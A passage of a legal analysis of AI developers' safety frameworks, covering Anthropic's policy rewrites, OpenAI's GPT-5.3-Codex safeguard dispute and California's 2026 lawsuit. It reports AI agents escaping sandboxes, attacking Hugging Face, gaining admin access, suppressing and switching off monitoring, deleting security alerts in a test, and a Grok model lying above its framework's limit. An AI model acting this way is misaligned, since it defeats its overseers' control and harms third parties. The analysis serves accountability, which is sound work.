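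Anthropic announced the change in a blog post, listed it in its log and called it a "comprehensive rewrite". It argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped alone while less careful ones carried on. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

After readers found parts of the new text unclear, Anthropic added a sentence in April stating that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. This doesn't restore the pledge, since any company is free to stop work on its own product. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in less than five months.

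### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has announced its revisions on its blog. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This caveat resembles OpenAI's clause on rivals but lacks its detailed conditions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own.

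xAI's February 2025 framework was labelled a draft, so nobody could reasonably have expected it to be permanent. No comparable dispute over a revision by Meta is known.

### Why the old text was not false

A bank advertises savings accounts at 4% interest and adds that the rate may change. If it cuts the rate to 3% in June, its March advertisement was still true.

Most safety frameworks work like the bank's advertisement. OpenAI used the phrase "living document" in both versions of its framework, and Anthropic also calls its policy a living document. About two months before publishing the new version, OpenAI used the phrase again in a paper for the Paris AI summit, which said the company remained committed to its voluntary promises (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had promised in Seoul to explain any changes publicly, so its incomplete change log arguably breaks that promise more clearly than the new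 rules do.

A developer's right to change its framework applies only to future conduct. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days later than its framework's three-month interval allowed. It extended the interval to six months in the new version of the framework. That made a repeat less likely, but the earlier evaluations were still late. If a large developer did the same today, SB 53 would let the state seek a penalty for breaking the old framework while it was in force.

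A rewrite can still lead to liability in at least three ways.

### Advertising a promise after deciding to drop it

The bank would have a problem if its directors voted on 1 May to cut the rate on 1 June and it still advertised 4% to new customers for the rest of May. It would be telling those customers that "rates may change" when it knew a cut was coming.

A developer would be in the same position if its leaders had approved a weaker framework while its sales staff were still telling customers about the stronger one. A claimant would need dated evidence of the decision, such as board minutes, and a later statement implying that the old commitment would remain in place. Drafts alone wouldn't be enough, because companies draft policies they never adopt, and a court is unlikely to require a company to announce every proposal its staff discuss.

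Anthropic's pledge to pause is the most obvious case to examine. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic published a log entry describing what it would have to do if a model crossed a particular threshold. One sentence in the entry began "Our RSP requires". Rewriting the whole policy probably took longer than two weeks, so the new version was presumably well advanced by then. Anthropic had also prepared a matching policy on reporting violations, which it released to staff that month.

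But the 10 February sentence was true, because the old policy still required those steps. It also concerned a threshold for automated AI research rather than the pledge to pause. A statement to a bank that week such as "customers can rely on us to pause if our safeguards aren't ready" would be much more useful to a claimant, but none is publicly known.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 was less risky in this respect. While the old version of its framework was still in force, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, so customers who saw the news had some warning.

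### Describing the new version as no weaker

A company that announces a change can still describe it misleadingly. Suppose a developer's old framework required ten tests and its new one requires seven. A claimant can compare the two documents to dispute the statement "our testing is as thorough as ever", but there is little that could be false in "we have updated our testing requirements".

OpenAI's announcement came closer to the second sentence. It promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks. OpenAI can point to real additions, including a new report on each model's safeguards and methods for measuring whether those safeguards work. A critic could answer that the old rule set a definite threshold, a score of "medium" or below, whereas the new one requires OpenAI's leaders to decide what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a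 post on an online forum, says the planned safeguards against misuse are fine directions but that it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. A court would probably treat "stronger" as an opinion about a document with both stricter and looser parts.

The change log's claim of "more detail" on testing would be a better basis for a lawsuit. The new version does give more detail, but the log omits that OpenAI had dropped a promise to fine-tune models for its tests, so the claim is plausibly a half-truth. OpenAI would reply that it published the full text with the log, and that anyone who cared about fine-tuning could compare the two versions. Publishing the full text might not cure a misleading summary, but the most likely readers of a change log are specialists, who may be harder to mislead.

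Anthropic's description of the amendment as "minor" is also an opinion, but it implies that Anthropic had some basis for it. Whether it did would depend largely on how many employees could access the weights. An internal message such as "we can't meet the old standard by launch, so we need to change the footnote" would be even more damaging, because it would suggest that Anthropic thought the amendment was very important.

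The April 2026 revisions raise a similar question on a smaller scale. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, which could mean either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress. AI would probably reach the threshold sooner under the productivity reading, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic said the update didn't significantly change the policy's substance. That seems fair if it had always meant overall progress, but less fair if its staff had been applying the productivity reading.

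### Customers who relied on the old terms

The FTC has long objected when companies change their privacy policies and apply the new terms to information they already hold. Its first case over this practice was against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme.

Gateway's privacy policy had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting out the information anyway, including the age ranges and genders of customers' children. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC brought three charges in 2004:

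- Gateway deceived customers by breaking the old policy while it was still in force;
- it acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one;
- it deceived customers by failing to notify them of the change, as it had promised.

Gateway settled without admitting wrongdoing and gave up $4,608, the amount it had earned from renting the information. It also agreed not to apply such changes retroactively again without customers' consent. The FTC similarly charged Facebook with unfairness, in a case settled in 2012, for changes that exposed information users had chosen to restrict. Because both cases settled, they show what the FTC considers unlawful but don't bind a court.

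Gateway's customers gave the company their details under one set of terms and couldn't take them back when the company used those details under another. A ChatGPT subscriber gives OpenAI money and data, but usually not in return for anything in its safety framework. If OpenAI weakens the framework, she can cancel, and she has already received the service she paid for before the change. Someone who read the framework on OpenAI's website but never signed up has given OpenAI nothing.

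A customer who couldn't leave would have a stronger argument that it relied on the framework. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's ruling against a pest control company that had sold long-term termite guarantees with a fixed annual fee, then raised the fee for more than 200,000 customers. A hospital that signs a three-year contract because a developer's framework promises outside audits would be in a similar position if the developer dropped the audits after three months. But Orkin's contracts specified the fee, while the hospital's contract may not mention the framework. If it doesn't, the developer will argue that the hospital agreed only to buy a service, and that the framework warned it of possible changes.

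The FTC could also argue that the rewrite was unfair without showing that customers gave anything up, since cancelling a subscription would not protect anyone from a catastrophe. It would still need evidence that the rewrite made serious harm likely, not just possible, and a changed footnote alone would hardly show that.

Gateway's third violation, failing to tell people about changes after promising to, fits safety frameworks best. Anthropic now says in its log that it will record all further changes both there and in the policy's own changelog. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard and left the change out, it would break a specific promise, and people who relied on the log would have no reason to compare every version themselves. OpenAI made no such promise in its list of "key changes".

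### SB 53's 30-day rule

SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its framework. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require an official to approve it.

A misleading justification for a change would probably count as a false statement, because it explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer drops a test for help with biological weapons and writes, "Our research found that the test did not predict real danger." If no such research exists, the statement is false, and the good-faith exception is unlikely to help a company that invented the research.

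The case is harder if the research exists but the developer dropped the test for another reason, such as avoiding a six-week launch delay. "We removed the test because it did not predict danger" would then be false, or at least misleading, because it gives the wrong motive. "The test did not predict danger, so removing it is justified" might be true. The act requires a justification, not the company's actual reasons, and a careful lawyer would choose the second sentence. The state could still argue that readers would take it as an explanation of why the company acted.

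The 30-day deadline also allows a gap between the rules a developer publishes and the rules it follows. Suppose a developer adopts weaker rules on 1 March, releases a model under them on 10 March and publishes them on 31 March. It has met the deadline, but its website showed the old rules for a month. The act allows that delay, as the developer would argue, but it doesn't allow false statements in the meantime. If an employee told a customer on 15 March that the company was following its published framework, the statement would be false.

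It may be unclear which document the rule covers. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, while its Frontier Governance Framework addresses specific legal duties. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Each company could argue that it can rewrite its better-known document without giving the state a justification. SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk would still cover what either company said about the rewrite.

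### Assessing the revisions

OpenAI disclosed and explained the addition of the clause on rivals and the removal of persuasion on the day it made those changes. Neither change would support a claim without evidence that OpenAI was still promoting the old rules after deciding to drop them. The claim over the fine-tuning change is somewhat stronger because the log obscured that change. A public prosecutor could bring a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law until about April 2029, but would have to show that the log was commercial speech and that the omission mattered to customers. Both would be difficult to show because the log is an appendix to a technical document.

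A claim over Anthropic's security amendment would depend on records nobody outside the company has seen. The timing is suspicious, but Anthropic was entitled to change the standard before it applied, and it published the change before releasing Claude Opus 4. Even if calling the change "minor" was misleading, a customer would have trouble proving a loss unless someone stole the model. A claim over the removal of the White House commitments from Anthropic's website would be even weaker, because the company said it was still keeping them.

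Version 3.0 dropped the most important commitment, but a claim over it would be weak on the public evidence because Anthropic publicly explained the change and its reasons. It was also the only main revision made after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published its justification on the day the new policy took effect, so it met SB 53's 30-day deadline if that rule applied. An investigator would need to establish when Anthropic's leaders decided to abandon the pledge and what its sales staff told business customers between that date and 24 February.

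## Releasing a model without safeguards the framework seemed to require

OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in force on 5 February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by leaving out safeguards the framework required. This appears to be the first public allegation under the act. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

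### The clause and OpenAI's reading

The disputed safeguards protect against *misalignment*, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions, such as by deceiving the developer or sabotaging the developer's work. The allegation doesn't concern OpenAI's separate safeguards against hackers misusing the model.

OpenAI's framework lists dangerous capabilities in a table, with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The dispute is about whether a condition in the risk column also limits the safeguards. OpenAI says it does in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which it published with the model.

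| Where the words appear | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for "High" cyber capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, risk column of the same row | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks |
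| System card | The safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

*Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the note that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that autonomy didn't matter. It promised to clarify what it meant in future versions.

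The requirement applies to OpenAI's own "large-scale" use of a model, not to the model's public release. OpenAI's developers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", so OpenAI could argue that this use was too limited to qualify, but its public defence has been about autonomy.

### Whether the model could act alone

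Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", meaning tests of related abilities. Internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It named Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line, as one of its proxies. The model scored 77.3%, up from 64% for the previous version. Without a threshold, an outsider can't tell whether that score is reassuring.

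Other results in the system card were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that held the security alerts, and deleted the alerts. A US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the security company Irregular found that it often gave up or asked for hints after being told not to.

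The Midas Project argues that OpenAI can't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule out that rating.

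An appendix to the framework supports him. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" there as one way to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, and says autonomy evaluations could establish it. Under that approach, weak tests count against the company. OpenAI could answer that it described the appendix as illustrative and that the framework allows its experts to use "holistic judgment".

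Their judgment is some evidence, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's members, and a finding of autonomy could have delayed the company's own use of the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has described similar pressure at Anthropic. Gallagher quotes him as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

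### Breaking the framework and lying about it

The allegation combines two possible violations of SB 53, failing to follow a framework and making a false statement about following it.

To prove that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, the state would have to show that the framework required the disputed safeguards for this model, that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale after SB 53 took effect, and that the safeguards OpenAI had in place fell short. OpenAI has nearly conceded the last point. It monitored its internal use of the model, but only by reviewing what the model had already done. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its best defense is therefore that the framework didn't require the disputed safeguards for this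 model.

A false-statement claim would most likely rest on one sentence in the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity under its framework, "activating the associated safeguards". If those safeguards include protections against misalignment, the sentence is false or misleading. OpenAI would say that the phrase refers to its protections against hackers, which it describes two sentences later. The state would reply that the phrase covers all the safeguards associated with a High rating.

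OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for software developers could support a second claim. On it, the company writes that its framework "requires additional safeguards" for GPT-5.3-Codex, and that these "include" training the model to refuse malicious requests. Because "include" doesn't promise a complete list, the statement is weaker evidence of falsity. But the page addresses customers who build on OpenAI's models, so it is more clearly commercial speech than the system card's discussion of internal risks.

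OpenAI could also argue that the framework's rules for High models never applied, because it had classified the model as High only as a precaution. That argument is harder to make because Sam Altman called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a launch-day post (Fortune, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI also described the safeguards for High models as "a necessary precaution".

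SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is less of an obstacle here than for safeguards against human hackers, because it expressly covers a model that evades its developer's control, the danger that misalignment safeguards address. An investigator would still need to confirm that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February, because the company didn't publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May.

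### Whose reading counts

Suppose a climbing gym posts a table of its safety rules. For the outdoor wall, the risk column says "in wet weather, climbers may slip", and the rule column says "a supervisor must be present". On a dry day, the gym leaves the wall unsupervised. Most members would say the gym broke its rule. The manager says he was thinking of rain when he wrote it.

OpenAI's argument is somewhat better than the manager's. The framework's safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk in the column beside it. Only one of those risks involves a model escaping OpenAI's controls, and it is the one that mentions long-range autonomy. It would make some sense to require protection against that risk only when both capabilities are present.

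But the safeguard already has a condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have added autonomy as another. OpenAI's reading also leaves little use for the appendix. High cyber capability is the only High category whose listed safeguards include protection against misalignment. If that protection applied only to autonomous models, a company would rarely have reason to satisfy the requirement by showing that a model wasn't autonomous.

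Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI writes that it should require a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High in any tracked category. Taken literally, this would have required a report for GPT-5.3-Codex even without its cyber rating, because OpenAI also treated the model as High for biological risk. But OpenAI listed the requirement only as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, in the row about autonomous models, so each side could cite the passage.

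One early outside reader interpreted the clause much as the Midas Project does. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. This reading helps the state because it predates the dispute, but the word "probably" also helps OpenAI argue that the framework's wording was unclear.

Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, as saying the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin accused OpenAI of calling the rule ambiguous instead of admitting that it had failed to follow its plan or update it in time.

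A court would probably ask how a reasonable outsider would understand the document. Courts generally read contracts this way, and they often resolve a real ambiguity against whoever drafted the text. A safety framework isn't a contract, but the same reasons apply. OpenAI chose the words and could have changed them, and the public can't check a company's conduct against a meaning the company never published.

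OpenAI could object that SB 53 lets developers choose their own rules, so a court should enforce the rule OpenAI meant to adopt. It could also argue that punishing a company for breaking an unclear rule is unfair because the company had no clear warning. That objection is serious when a legislature wrote the rule, but much less persuasive when the company wrote it. A more practical concern is that developers may respond to strict readings by replacing "require" with "may" in their frameworks.

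The text supports the Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. If a court adopts the Midas Project's stricter reading, an honest mistake about the meaning wouldn't excuse the missing safeguards, because the good-faith exception covers only statements.

### When OpenAI adopted its reading

On the false-statement claim, OpenAI could rely on the exception even if its reading is wrong, as long as it honestly held that reading and had reasonable grounds for it when it published the system card.

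OpenAI had advance notice that its models might need the safeguards for High cyber capability. In the November 2025 system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, it said it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". The next month it told Axios, in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. It also noted that its models could work alone for longer.

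If the December list included misalignment safeguards and OpenAI adopted its narrower reading only when those safeguards weren't ready, the reading would look like an excuse. If the list left them out because the model wasn't autonomous, OpenAI would have good evidence that it held this reading before needing to rely on it.

"Recently realized" could mean that everyone at OpenAI had always understood the rule in the narrower way, and that someone then pointed out that outsiders might not. It could also mean that someone read the clause in January and saw that the company was about to break it. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model, which the company could have done by publishing a two-line amendment in December.

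The note could also create a problem under SB 53's 30-day rule. If it only clarified what the framework already required, OpenAI had nothing more to publish. But if it narrowed the requirement, it may have been a material modification, which would have triggered the rule. OpenAI was still writing the next version of the framework in August.

### Does the note cure a misleading statement?

Anyone who read the whole system card would have learned how OpenAI interpreted the clause, that its monitoring fell short of the standard for internal deployment, and that the company had no robust test of autonomy. It would therefore be difficult to argue that the introduction deceived them.

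The note comes on page 29, but the sentence about activating safeguards is in the introduction. A purchasing manager at a bank might read only the introduction and conclude that OpenAI had applied every safeguard its framework called for. The FTC's view of small print would help the state. But a system card isn't an advertisement, and readers who care about a safeguard for internal use will probably read the section on internal deployment.

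The disclosure probably defeats a false-statement claim based on the system card alone, unless OpenAI's records show that it didn't believe its own explanation. But the disclosure doesn't automatically correct statements OpenAI made elsewhere. If a salesperson told the bank that OpenAI had applied "everything our framework requires", the bank would have had no reason to look at page 29.

The note can't remedy a failure to follow the framework, and OpenAI's description of the limits of its own monitoring might even help the state prove one. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but he concedes that SB 53 in this case punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

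### The records that would decide it

OpenAI should have most of the relevant records, because it promised in the framework to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning.

| Record | Would help the state if it shows | Would help OpenAI if it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the clause from spring 2025 | Staff removed a reference to autonomy from the safeguards column | The drafters wanted the safeguards only for autonomous models |
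| Plans from late 2025 for models reaching High | Misalignment safeguards were on the list | They were off the list because of the autonomy condition |
| The advisory group's decisions | The group approved the reading days before release | The group had discussed and adopted it months earlier |
| Results of the proxy tests | Staff chose a pass mark after seeing the scores | They had set one in advance, and the model fell below it |
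| Logs of internal use | Hundreds of staff used the model after it was rated High | A small team tested it |
| Employees' reports under the company's policy for raising concerns | Someone warned that the release would break the framework | Nobody at OpenAI read the clause that way |

Drafts would be more useful for judging good faith than for interpreting the clause, because outsiders never saw them. OpenAI says employees may request summaries of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendations, so leaks are possible.

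### The official response and the July allegations

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is known. If the one-year limit for state penalties applies, California has until early February 2027 to sue over the system card. It could still bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law after that.

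The allegation returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, and the models reportedly worked on their own for days. If so, they seemed to meet both conditions OpenAI had set in February. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked, "So where are the safeguards now?" in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026).

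These facts would make a stronger case than those from February because the state could accept OpenAI's own interpretation. The state would still have to show that OpenAI was using the models internally on a large scale, and a company could argue that testing a model isn't the same as deploying it. The break-in also doesn't prove what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, since that was an earlier and presumably weaker model.

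Several experts also claimed in July that the models had reached the "Critical" level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the framework, but he acknowledged that one of the two tests was unclear. That test requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. The other test covers new attack strategies against "hardened targets", a phrase the framework doesn't define. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

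In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposals included protections to stop models from "circumventing internal security controls", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wrote that it had also paused some training for two weeks while it tested and secured its research environments. These steps show that OpenAI now takes the danger of misaligned models in its own systems seriously, but they are weak evidence of what its framework required in February. Courts are often reluctant to treat later improvements as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage companies from improving.

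### Similar allegations against xAI and Google

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes an alleged violation by xAI that leaves much less room for interpretation. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that set a numerical limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher responds that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts on its own.

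If the framework made no exception for coding models, this breach would be easier to prove than OpenAI's. xAI may already have known the model's MASK score when it published the limit on 20 August, a week before exceeding it. If so, it announced a rule it was about to break. The date of the MASK test would therefore be important evidence of promissory fraud, though a claim would still require someone who relied on the rule and suffered a loss.

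SB 53 wasn't in force in August 2025. If xAI was still deploying the model under the same limit in 2026, the state could argue that each day of deployment violated the framework, while xAI would say that it made the only relevant decision the previous summer.

The allegation against Google over its February 2026 Deep Think upgrade does fall within the period SB 53 covers. Like OpenAI's case, it depends on whether a condition in the framework was met, here a material increase in performance. But Google's defence is about which model the upgrade ran on, so it doesn't depend on the framework's intended meaning.

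Gallagher complains that the compliance framework Anthropic published for SB 53 sets out levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. If that is right, an allegation like the one against OpenAI would be almost impossible to bring against Anthropic under that framework.

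## Claims about containment and monitoring, and the 2026 lawsuits

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is mainly about what OpenAI's framework meant, whereas California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is mainly about what was happening on OpenAI's own computers, which a court can check.

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled customers and the public about how carefully it tested them.

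### What OpenAI allegedly said and did

The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. These are the state's paraphrases, and a court will have to judge OpenAI's exact words, which may have been more cautious.

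Against those assurances, the state makes several allegations about what happened:

- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.
- Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and by its own account OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
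- Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The last of these is an admission, if the state has reported it accurately. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but as IBTimes UK pointed out, the figure counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Losing control" might mean anything from an agent opening a file it shouldn't have to an attack lasting days. The dates of the incidents matter more than the total. An assurance given in July would look very bad if OpenAI had known about all 80 in June, but incidents it first found in a review that autumn wouldn't show that it knew about them when the assurance was given.

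### Checking a statement about the present

A fraud claim over OpenAI's pledge of computing power depends on what its leaders intended, but deciding whether a monitor was running on a particular night does not. The relevant records should exist unless an AI agent deleted them.

| Subject of the assurance | Records that would test it | What would suggest it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sandboxes | Network settings, security reviews, reports of earlier escapes | A route to the internet was open when OpenAI made the statement |
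| Constant oversight | Monitoring logs, alerts, notes on who read them | Whole sessions ran unmonitored, or alerts went unread |
| Strict control | Approvals for each test, staff rotas, tests of the off switch | Staff ran tests that nobody had approved or could quickly stop |

The escape doesn't prove that the claim about sandboxes was false. A sandbox can be secure when the claim is made and fail later, and most customers know that "secure" doesn't mean unbreakable. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that its agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. That helps explain the break-in at Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI failed to contain the agents.

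Earlier escapes are much better evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, about a month before the attack. If OpenAI described its sandboxes as secure after that, the description was probably false, even if no one at the company had noticed the June incident.

The claim of constant oversight looks weaker still, because "constant" leaves little room for error. OpenAI's best answer may be that it meant automated oversight. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluators including METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to the models on how to behave. A specialist might count this kind of software as oversight, but a hospital manager would more likely picture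 a person who can see what the agents are doing and stop them.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its assurance of constant monitoring was true only if the monitoring software worked. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and Bonta cites this in the complaint. If agents could also do this in June, the assurance was false. But the October report concerned agents in internal use, so the state would have to show that the test systems had the same weakness in June.

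The state also complains that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during research. There is a legitimate reason to do this, since testers can't learn whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. But without the safeguards, only the sandbox and the monitors protect other people's computers from the model. A company that advertises the safeguards on its products without mentioning this hasn't necessarily misled anyone, but it may have if it says that it applies appropriate safeguards "throughout development".

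The falsity claim is harder to make because OpenAI had admitted in its GPT-5.3-Codex system card, published that February, that its monitoring of internal use fell short of its framework's standard. OpenAI can argue that anyone who followed the subject knew its monitoring had limits. The state can reply that OpenAI also knew this, five months before the attack, and should have stopped giving broader assurances elsewhere. Both arguments seem right, and which matters more depends on where the broader assurances appeared and who read them.

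### What OpenAI knew, and when

The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open whether OpenAI knew that its agents were getting out. The company knew if its staff saw the signs and ignored them. If they missed the signs, it didn't know, but then it is hard to see what the constant oversight consisted of.

OpenAI has a similar problem with its own account. It says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which helps defend it against the charge of lying. But it also concedes that for days nobody at the company noticed hundreds of its agents attacking another business, which is evidence that the assurances were untrue.

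That trade-off is bad for OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), because the state doesn't have to prove knowledge. Bonta nevertheless alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards, and that it had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Proof of knowledge could help him, since judges consider how wilful the misconduct was when setting UCL penalties.

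A few days can matter a great deal, as this invented timeline shows. On 1 June, a developer states on its website, "Our monitors review every test session." On 10 June, a monitor flags an agent that has reached the internet. On 12 June, an analyst closes the alert as a false alarm without checking it. On 20 June, a salesperson sends a bank a link to the page and adds, "No agent has ever left our test environment." On 11 July, agents attack another company.

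The sentence on the website may be true throughout, because a monitor did review the session and worked as intended. The salesperson's sentence is false, and under the UCL it doesn't matter that he believed it. Under SB 53, the exception for honest and reasonable statements would depend on whether the company had a sensible way to check such claims. A system that lets one analyst dismiss an escape without review probably doesn't qualify. A fraud claim by the bank would be difficult unless someone who knew about the escape had approved the message, or the analyst's carelessness amounted to recklessness.

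If the analyst had instead written "confirmed escape, do not tell sales", the bank would have a good fraud case. So a claimant will want the notes attached to each alert, not just the number of alerts.

OpenAI's statements after July should be considered separately, because by then the company knew a great deal. In response to the state's subpoena, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, continued a wider review of model activity, notified affected organisations and published its findings. The claim about strengthened safeguards carries little legal risk, since almost any improvement makes it true. The claim to have notified affected organisations is riskier, because if OpenAI had identified a victim by then and not told it, the statement would have misled readers and OpenAI could not convincingly plead ignorance. Bonta accuses the company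 of "misrepresentations" about the extent of the problem, but no evidence has been made public that this statement was false.

### Who relied on the assurances

Hugging Face was harmed by the attack, not by anything OpenAI had said about its sandboxes. The deception claim concerns other people, mainly OpenAI's customers.

A sandbox that fails to contain AI agents arguably makes no difference to the answers a ChatGPT subscriber gets, but it may matter to businesses that give OpenAI confidential information. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. It doesn't allege in the complaint's introduction that the agents reached customers' data, but a bank deciding whether to upload its loan files would want to know that they might be able to. This makes the case similar to the one against SolarWinds, in which a judge thought that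 false claims about access controls plainly mattered to customers who needed security.

The state can rely on the UCL's ban on deception only if the claims also count as commercial speech. They satisfy most of the test from the Nike case, because OpenAI sells access to its models and was describing its own operations. The rest of the test is whether a claim was aimed at customers, which depends on where it appeared. A security page for business clients almost certainly was, and an appendix in a research paper probably wasn't. The state alleges that the statements misled "both OpenAI's customers and the public", so it seems to be relying on several of them.

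### Why the UCL and public nuisance

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and the section of California's Civil Code that lets public officials end a public nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53.

The state could still rely on SB 53 through the UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices, but it isn't clear whether it has done so. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the alleged practices as "unfair and unlawful", while the Los Angeles Times describes them as "unfair" or "fraudulent", and neither mentions SB 53. Given the allegations of unauthorised access, the state could also base an "unlawful" claim on its computer hacking law, although that law largely covers people who enter a computer knowingly.

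If a UCL claim were based on a violation of SB 53, OpenAI could defend itself with the act's good-faith exception, because a statement that qualifies for the exception doesn't violate the act. By alleging directly that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, the state avoids the exception and doesn't have to show that a statement about sandboxes was a statement about catastrophic risk.

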